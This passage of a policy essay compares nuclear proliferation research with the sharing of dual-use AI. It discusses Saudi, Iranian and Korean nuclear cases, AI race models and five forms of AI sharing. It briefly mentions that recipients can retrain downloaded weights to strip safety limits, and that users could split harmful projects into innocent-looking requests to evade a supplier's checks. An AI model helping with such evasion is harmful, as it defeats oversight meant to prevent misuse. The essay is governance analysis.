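| Turkey | 2018 | Russia |
| Egypt | 2022 | Russia |

There is no public evidence that any of these countries has started a weapons programme, though some looked like plausible candidates. Egypt had pursued weapons until 1974, and in 2019 Turkey's President Erdoğan complained that other countries had nuclear missiles while Turkey was not allowed any. Russia has stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus since 2023, but it keeps control of them.

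This record fits the argument of Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, but it is weak evidence for it. By the end of 2026 the five countries had spent about 50 country-years with a reactor running or under construction. At Miller's rate for countries without an energy programme, about 0.2 percent a year, the chance that none of the five started a weapons programme would be 90 percent. If reactors multiplied the annual risk by five, the chance would still be 61 percent.

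The record doesn't refute Fuhrmann either. All five countries signed agreements, but Fuhrmann expects the danger to appear in a security crisis after a country has received nuclear help, and such a crisis may not have come yet. The terms of the agreements also varied. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, so its peaceful record is weak evidence of how buyers that have kept those options will behave.

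The United States and India completed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in 2008, after the Bush administration had argued that it would bring reactor sales. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American research and advocacy group, notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since then.

Syria received foreign help that was probably meant for a bomb, but the datasets would not record it. It secretly built a reactor suited to making plutonium, with North Korean help, and Israel bombed the site in 2007 before the reactor had started. (Syria denied that it was a reactor.) Miller's measure would not count it as an energy programme because the building had no visible power lines. Kroenig's rule leaves out reactors of any kind, and a list of published agreements can't include a secret one.

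### Pakistan's customers

None of the three states that received Pakistan's enrichment technology had a bomb when Kroenig's data end.

Libya had wanted a bomb for decades before the help arrived, but it made little use of that help. When it gave up its programme in 2003, it had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges, and many of the parts were still in boxes. Hymans and Kemp would expect this outcome in a country that couldn't run a large research project.

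North Korea also wanted the bomb before Pakistan helped it, but it made good use of the help, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. By then it had already tested two weapons. Pakistan's help probably let North Korea build a larger arsenal, but North Korea made its first bomb with plutonium from its own reactor.

Iran based its early centrifuges on the Pakistani design. Four decades after the first sensitive help Kroenig lists for Iran, it can enrich uranium but is not known to have built a weapon. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and in 2021 Iran suspended the Additional Protocol, which allows stricter IAEA inspections. In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, partly to end its ability to develop a nuclear weapon (Altoona Mirror, 2026). Iran insists that its enrichment is peaceful.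 By late July, the peace talks had stalled with the nuclear programme still in dispute (The Korea Times, *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Washington was still pressing Iran to hand over its enriched uranium (de Guzman, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

Iran's case supports part of Kroenig's argument, since the help gave it an ability that other governments have struggled to take away. But that ability has not so far been enough to produce a bomb. Detection and sanctions held Iran back for years, as Miller's theory would predict, although its secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public only in 2002. The war is a counterexample to Fuhrmann and Tkach's finding that countries with enrichment plants are less likely to be the target of military disputes, since Iran's plants were one of the reasons for the attack.

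Kroenig's full list allows a somewhat better test. Nine of the twelve recipients had no bomb in 2000. At the old rates (1.5 percent a year for recipients and about 0.1 percent for everyone else), about three of those nine and nearly four other countries should have acquired one by the end of 2026. Only North Korea did. It was a recipient, as Kroenig would predict, but its first bomb didn't depend on the help.

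The total number of new nuclear states is more informative, because seven would have been expected at the old rates and only one appeared. If those rates still held, a total that low would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Sensitive nuclear help may still multiply a country's risk by as much as before, but from a much lower starting point. The slowdown also fits poorly with Kroenig's view that the ability to build nuclear weapons explains proliferation better than the desire for them. If Kemp is right that nearly every state could build centrifuges, more countries have had the ability since 2000 than ever before, and almost none has used it to build a bomb.

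### Enrichment in Saudi Arabia

The American agreement with Saudi Arabia could provide a more direct test, because the Saudi case may combine a civil agreement, a security threat and an enrichment plant. The two governments signed the agreement in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress in August. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected it to come into force later that month. However, Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers, and the new Congress could still obstruct it. Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

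According to the Arms Control Association, the text allows enrichment only after the two countries complete a two-year joint study and agree in writing. Enrichment would be limited to 5 percent uranium-235 at first, and could rise to 20 percent, much closer to weapons grade, after a further study. The United States would not share centrifuge designs, and one option is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the machines. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport 2026) cites a newspaper report that Saudi Arabia will be free to pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the joint study doesn't support it.

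The agreement with Saudi Arabia doesn't require the Additional Protocol. A separate safeguards arrangement gives IAEA inspectors extra access, but only to sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association objects that inspectors may be unable to follow up evidence of secret work elsewhere. Its concern is understandable, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

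Saudi Arabia's response if Iran gets close to a bomb will help test Fuhrmann's theory. But the prince's remark came eight years before the agreement, so if Saudi Arabia starts a weapons programme, nobody will be able to say that civil nuclear help created its desire for one.

A black-box enrichment plant would also be hard to code under Kroenig's rule, because it would be on Saudi soil but the Saudis might learn nothing from it unless information leaked or they seized the plant. If the United States did transfer enrichment technology, that would contradict Kroenig's theory of supply, which says that a country strong enough to invade the recipient has the most to lose from such help. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never given this technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

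Gheorghe's market theory fits this case better. Washington had insisted on stricter terms for more than a decade, and Saudi Arabia has sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Supporters of the deal argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with fewer safeguards, which is how Gheorghe expects competition to weaken a supplier's conditions. But neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Russia prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors, so the competition may be weaker than supporters suggest.

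### South Korea's request

South Korea wants more freedom to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. It has a clearer commercial reason than Saudi Arabia, since it runs many power reactors and sells reactors abroad. But it also pursued a bomb in the 1970s and faces a nuclear-armed North Korea.

Park (2026) reported in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* that formal negotiations on carrying out the 2025 summit agreements between the South Korean and US presidents opened in June. By September the two governments were discussing changes to their nuclear cooperation agreement, according to The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026). The summit agreements also include a South Korean pledge to invest $350 billion in the United States. In November, *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reported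 that delays in the investment were holding back the nuclear cooperation.

If Washington agrees, Fuhrmann's measure would count a new agreement. Kroenig's would probably count nothing, because permission for South Korea to use its own technology is not a transfer. Miller's would not change, since South Korea already has power reactors. Miller's theory is still relevant, because South Korea relies on exports and foreign fuel and so has a lot to lose from sanctions. If South Korea gets both technologies and never builds a bomb, that would support Miller's account of restraint. If it does build one, Hymans's theory predicts it will do so quickly.

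Researchers may have to wait decades for either outcome, and even then they won't be able to treat South Korea as a separate case. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) uses the Saudi terms to argue that South Korea should have enrichment too. Saudi Arabia has tied its own choice to Iran's, and Davenport reports that senators have warned the Saudi deal could make Iran less willing to give up enrichment. A regression would count the three countries as separate observations, but they provide less evidence than three independent cases because each government is reacting to what the others get.

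## What the findings suggest about sharing dual-use AI

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) copy the exchange in the NPT by offering help with useful AI to countries that accept limits on dangerous AI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, modelled one such plan on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate their most advanced AI systems for safety and share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop non-members from undercutting the deal, partly by controlling exports of the specialised chips used to train and run AI. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software.

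O'Keefe warns that a badly designed plan could let a country take the help, leave the agreement and keep what it had received. It might keep the chips or a model's weights, the numbers set during training that are needed to run the model. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem, since they could stop fuel deliveries but couldn't take back what engineers had learned.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) list more ways to share. A supplier can provide resources for developing AI, access to finished systems or some of the money earned from AI. They suggest making access conditional on safety rules, but warn that sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities or be used for coercion. They cite the IAEA's technical cooperation projects as a precedent for training AI specialists abroad, but Brown and Kaplow linked some of those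 projects to weapons programmes.

Some plans would also penalise countries that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that sharing is owed to people whether or not their governments offer anything in return. They give the example of a family of London barber-surgeons who kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. If they are right, a supplier has to consider the people harmed by a refusal as well as the risk of misuse. The statistical studies of nuclear help estimate only the risk. But the claim they defend is to material benefit, which a supplier could often provide through services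 or money when sharing the technology itself would be dangerous.

### When would a leader share?

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model to examine when rivals would keep to such a bargain without anyone to enforce it. In each period, two states, a leader and a laggard, decide whether to fund AI research. Research may produce a discovery, but may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce "transformative AI", which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage at the other's expense. At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge.

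Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If either state cheats, both stop cooperating for good. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also less frequent because only one state is experimenting.

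Whether both states accept depends on the size of the gap. In one worked example, they agree only if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. Stafford and Trager see the same pattern in the NPT, where the superpowers promised civil technology partly because several other countries were close to being able to build a bomb. They cite Kroenig, Fuhrmann, and Brown and Kaplow as evidence that help can be dangerous, but argue that offering it was crucial in getting countries to join the treaty.

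In this model, shared knowledge leaves the laggard able to resume the race. Fuhrmann regards that ability as a danger, but the bargain depends on it, because the threat of a resumed race gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Paying the laggard to stay out can fail because the gap keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader then stops paying. If the laggard foresees this, it refuses the deal at the start.

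Stafford and Trager mention, but do not model, the option of letting the laggard use a technology without learning how it works. One example is hosted access, where users send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's computers. Hosted access is safer to give than knowledge because the recipient learns little about building a model. But this also leaves the recipient with little to fall back on if the supplier breaks its promise.

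In the model, the bargain may still hold when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, if transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would do serious harm. But the model assumes that the knowledge the leader shares causes no accidents when the laggard uses it, and it leaves out criminals and other third parties who might steal the technology. It can help explain why states would agree to share, but it can't be used to estimate how often recipients would misuse what they got.

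### Sharing safety knowledge

Sharing knowledge of how to make AI safer can increase the total risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states developing a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. How much risk a state accepts depends on enmity, defined as how bad it would be for the other side to win.

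When the powerful version becomes safer, a state that had been holding back may decide to use it. As a simplified example, suppose two states each deploy once. The weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the powerful one has a 20 percent chance. Shared research then cuts the powerful version's risk to 12 percent.

| Invented rivals | Version used before | Chance of a disaster before | Version used after | Chance of a disaster after |
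|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate enmity | Weaker | 9.8% | Powerful | 22.6% |
| High enmity | Powerful | 36.0% | Powerful | 22.6% |

Sharing the same research more than doubles the risk between moderate rivals, who switch from the weaker version to the powerful one, and cuts it by over a third between bitter rivals, who were already using the powerful one. Sharing would reduce the risk between moderate rivals only if it made the powerful version safer than the weaker one had been.

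Stafford and colleagues find a similar jump in their full model. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful versions if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent, and hold back if it is above about 20 percent. Research that lowered this chance from 21 to 16 percent would make a disaster more likely overall. They suggest scientists should sometimes wait to share safety research until it can reduce the risk by a large amount. The model shows a possible danger, but we can't use it to predict when a particular exchange would be harmful, because nobody can measure enmity or the risk of a new AI system this precisely.

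Helping a rival catch up can also lower or raise the risk. A bitter rival that is behind but has a usable technology may gamble on it, and may become more careful once it has a fair chance of winning. If the rival is less hostile, or its technology is too weak to be worth the gamble, the risk rises as it catches up.

Cooperation on AI safety can also spread knowledge that has other uses. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risks that joint research will advance AI capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on preventing nuclear accidents and theft offers a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites Ding's finding that more complex safety technologies were harder to share because explaining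 them could expose secrets, so the two sides needed a good deal of trust.

### Telling civil use from military use

A supplier that sets conditions also needs a way to check that they are met. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared twenty-four technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an outsider could tell military from civil use, and how many other secrets an inspector might learn.

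Civil and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states can let inspectors in without revealing much else. When West German officials discussed the planned NPT inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage in their nuclear industry but did not mention wider military risks.

Space technology has been harder to control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and inspectors checking for weapons might learn about many other military systems. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to raise the same two problems, because military and civil systems may look identical and will be used nearly everywhere. They suggest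 that governments set rules for how states use AI instead of limiting which systems they have.

Their theory is about rivals who must inspect each other. A company that runs a model for foreign customers can more easily check how they use it, because their requests pass through its own computers. How much a supplier can check therefore depends on what it shares.

### Five things a supplier can share

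The nuclear studies measure a clear outcome, whether a state sought or built a bomb. With AI, a recipient might build a dangerous model of its own or use the supplier's model to do harm, for instance in a cyberattack. The hardest step is different in each case. The table compares five kinds of help and gives the nuclear finding that would apply if the analogy held.

| What is shared | Can the supplier cut it off? | Can the supplier see misuse? | Does it supply the hardest step? | Closest nuclear finding |
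|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | Partly | For using a model, yes; for building one, mostly no | Miller on reactors that need foreign fuel |
| Chips | Only new deliveries and support | Rarely, unless it runs the data centre | Often, for building a model | Kroenig on enrichment plants |
| Downloadable weights | No | No | For using a model, yes; for building one, a head start | Kroenig on bomb designs and weapons-grade material |
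| Training methods | No | No | Only if the recipient also has chips, data and skilled staff | Kroenig on bomb designs |
| Staff training | Only future courses | No | Rarely on its own | Fuhrmann on agreements; Brown and Kaplow on IAEA projects |

The supplier of a hosted AI model can cut off a country that uses it, much as a fuel supplier can cut off a country whose power stations run on imported fuel. If the country's hospitals and businesses depend on the model, it has a lot to lose from being cut off, and Miller explains the restraint of countries with nuclear power in the same way. That restraint would fail if the supplier were unwilling to act. A company may hesitate to cut off a large customer, just as the United States sometimes waived sanctions. The supplier may also fail to notice misuse if the customer divides a harmful project into requests that look innocent.

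Hosted access could be more like a sensitive transfer in one respect. O'Keefe notes that a lack of practical skill may be an important obstacle to making a biological weapon, and that future models could help by answering questions as problems arise. Chinese technicians gave Pakistan this kind of help with enrichment. A model with this ability could help many users at once, and the supplier would have to recognise the misuse to stop it.

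AI chips are in some ways closer to centrifuges than to highly enriched uranium, which is O'Keefe's comparison. Like centrifuges, they aren't used up, and they can do harmless or harmful work. A country that leaves an agreement can keep using its chips until they wear out or become obsolete. If chips are the main obstacle to building a powerful model, Kroenig's results suggest that supplying them is much riskier than general help. But buying chips doesn't teach a country to make them, whereas China and Pakistan got nuclear designs or training that they could build on.

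A supplier can keep more control by renting out computing power. Dennis and colleagues point out that it can adjust or withdraw this access at any time. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended continuing to work with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on secure data centres, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. If American companies ran such a centre, it would resemble the "black box" enrichment plant proposed for Saudi Arabia, and the host government could likewise seize it. CNAS also wanted Washington to promote useful AI applications so that partners would feel less need for advanced computing power of their own. Nuclear suppliers similarly guarantee fuel to a country so that it has less reason to enrich uranium itself.

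Downloadable weights come closest to the transfers that Kroenig found most dangerous. The developer has already done the expensive training, and running the model takes far less computing power than training one. The recipient can also retrain the model to remove its safety limits. Unlike a shipment of weapons-grade uranium, weights can be copied, so they never run out. But Kroenig's estimate of an eightfold increase in risk rests on only three successful recipients, so it is too uncertain to apply to AI.

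Information about training methods also can't be taken back, but it may be of little use alone. Dennis and colleagues note that a developer needs chips, data and skilled people as well. Montgomery made a similar point about nuclear know-how. Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that if ordinary engineers can eventually work out a method for themselves, keeping it secret only delays them.

The evidence that staff training is dangerous is the weakest of the five. Fuhrmann's results for training agreements could reflect the motives of the governments that signed them, and many IAEA projects were small. Trained people also emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, and Yugoslavia lost nuclear scientists this way too. But refusing to train people also has risks, because a country without trained staff can't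 check a foreign model for faults or enforce safety rules.

### What suppliers have done so far

American policy on AI exports has changed quickly. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule" as one of its last acts, covering sales of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights. The rule placed almost no restrictions on close allies, the tightest on countries under arms embargoes, and intermediate ones on all other countries. It did not restrict weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and that July the president ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications.

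A rule like this would make the effect of chip exports hard to study because it favours allies, as nuclear suppliers do. If the United States sends most of its chips to close allies and those allies never misuse them, researchers will learn little about what would happen if it sent chips to other countries.

Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and calls this part of the most consequential diplomatic story of the age. The nuclear record is a reason to wait before judging the framework's importance. Many nuclear power agreements never led to a reactor, so joining a framework may be a poor guide to who receives chips or models.

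Chinese developers have published model weights, which makes some of these controls easier to avoid. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, anyone with suitable computers could download and run it, including in countries to which Washington restricted chip sales. China's government also promotes sharing, and Dennis and colleagues note that "shared benefits" is one of the three basic principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. A country that dislikes American conditions may therefore have an alternative, at least for models.

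AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* finds some encouragement in the Cold War, when companies from both sides competed to sell nuclear technology while their governments signed arms control agreements. In Gheorghe's less encouraging history of the nuclear market, competition weakened the conditions on sales until suppliers began to coordinate. They could then block the delivery of further reprocessing plants. If AI suppliers reached a similar agreement, they could withhold their next models, but they could not take back weights that had already been published.

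### Where the comparison breaks down

A study like Kroenig's would be nearly impossible for published AI models. Kroenig could compare recipients with other countries. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so once a developer publishes them, nearly every country can have the model on the same day, and researchers have no comparison group. They could compare the years before and after publication, but much else would have changed. Hatz notes that even supporters of chip controls see releasing weights as a risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

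The suppliers are different too. Governments decided on most sensitive nuclear transfers, usually for strategic reasons, but private companies develop the leading AI models and may publish them to attract customers or researchers. The selection effect could therefore be smaller, since a commercial release has little to do with whether any one recipient wants weapons. A government also can't promise to share a model, or threaten to withdraw it, unless it has some power over the company.

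AI also has no exact equivalent of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are hard to make, which helps explain why so much civil nuclear help did no visible harm. Chips are a partial equivalent for training a large model, but much less so for running one. The reassuring nuclear results, such as Miller's, may therefore apply less well to AI than the worrying ones.

Building a bomb has always taken a government programme lasting years, so other governments had time to notice and could threaten sanctions. A small group might misuse an AI model within days and would have no foreign trade to lose. The nuclear studies can't measure that danger because they cover only decisions by states. But if such misuse turned out to be common, researchers would have far more events to study than the few nuclear weapons programmes.

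Some differences from nuclear technology make AI safer to share. Most uses of a general model are harmless, and some protect people. Dennis and colleagues give the example of sharing AI for cyber defence, which could stop an attack from spreading across borders. A country that finds and repairs a flaw in widely used software also makes other countries safer.

Hatz replies to critics of the nuclear comparison that it can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ, that is worth knowing before anyone tries it. Failed nuclear policies can also offer lessons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. By one account that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China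 could see a plan like O'Keefe's the same way, because the plan would start with the United States and its allies and rely on their control of chips.

Hatz also cites Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms agreements. Baker argues that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. This approach suits large data centres, where the equipment is expensive and hard to hide, but it doesn't help with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

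Governments could also avoid some of the data gaps that have made nuclear assistance hard to study. They could record which agreements a country signed, which chips and services it actually received, and when. They could record refused requests too, which are missing from the nuclear data. Companies that offer hosted access already know who their customers are and could report serious misuse in a common form, but nobody has a complete list of who receives downloadable weights.
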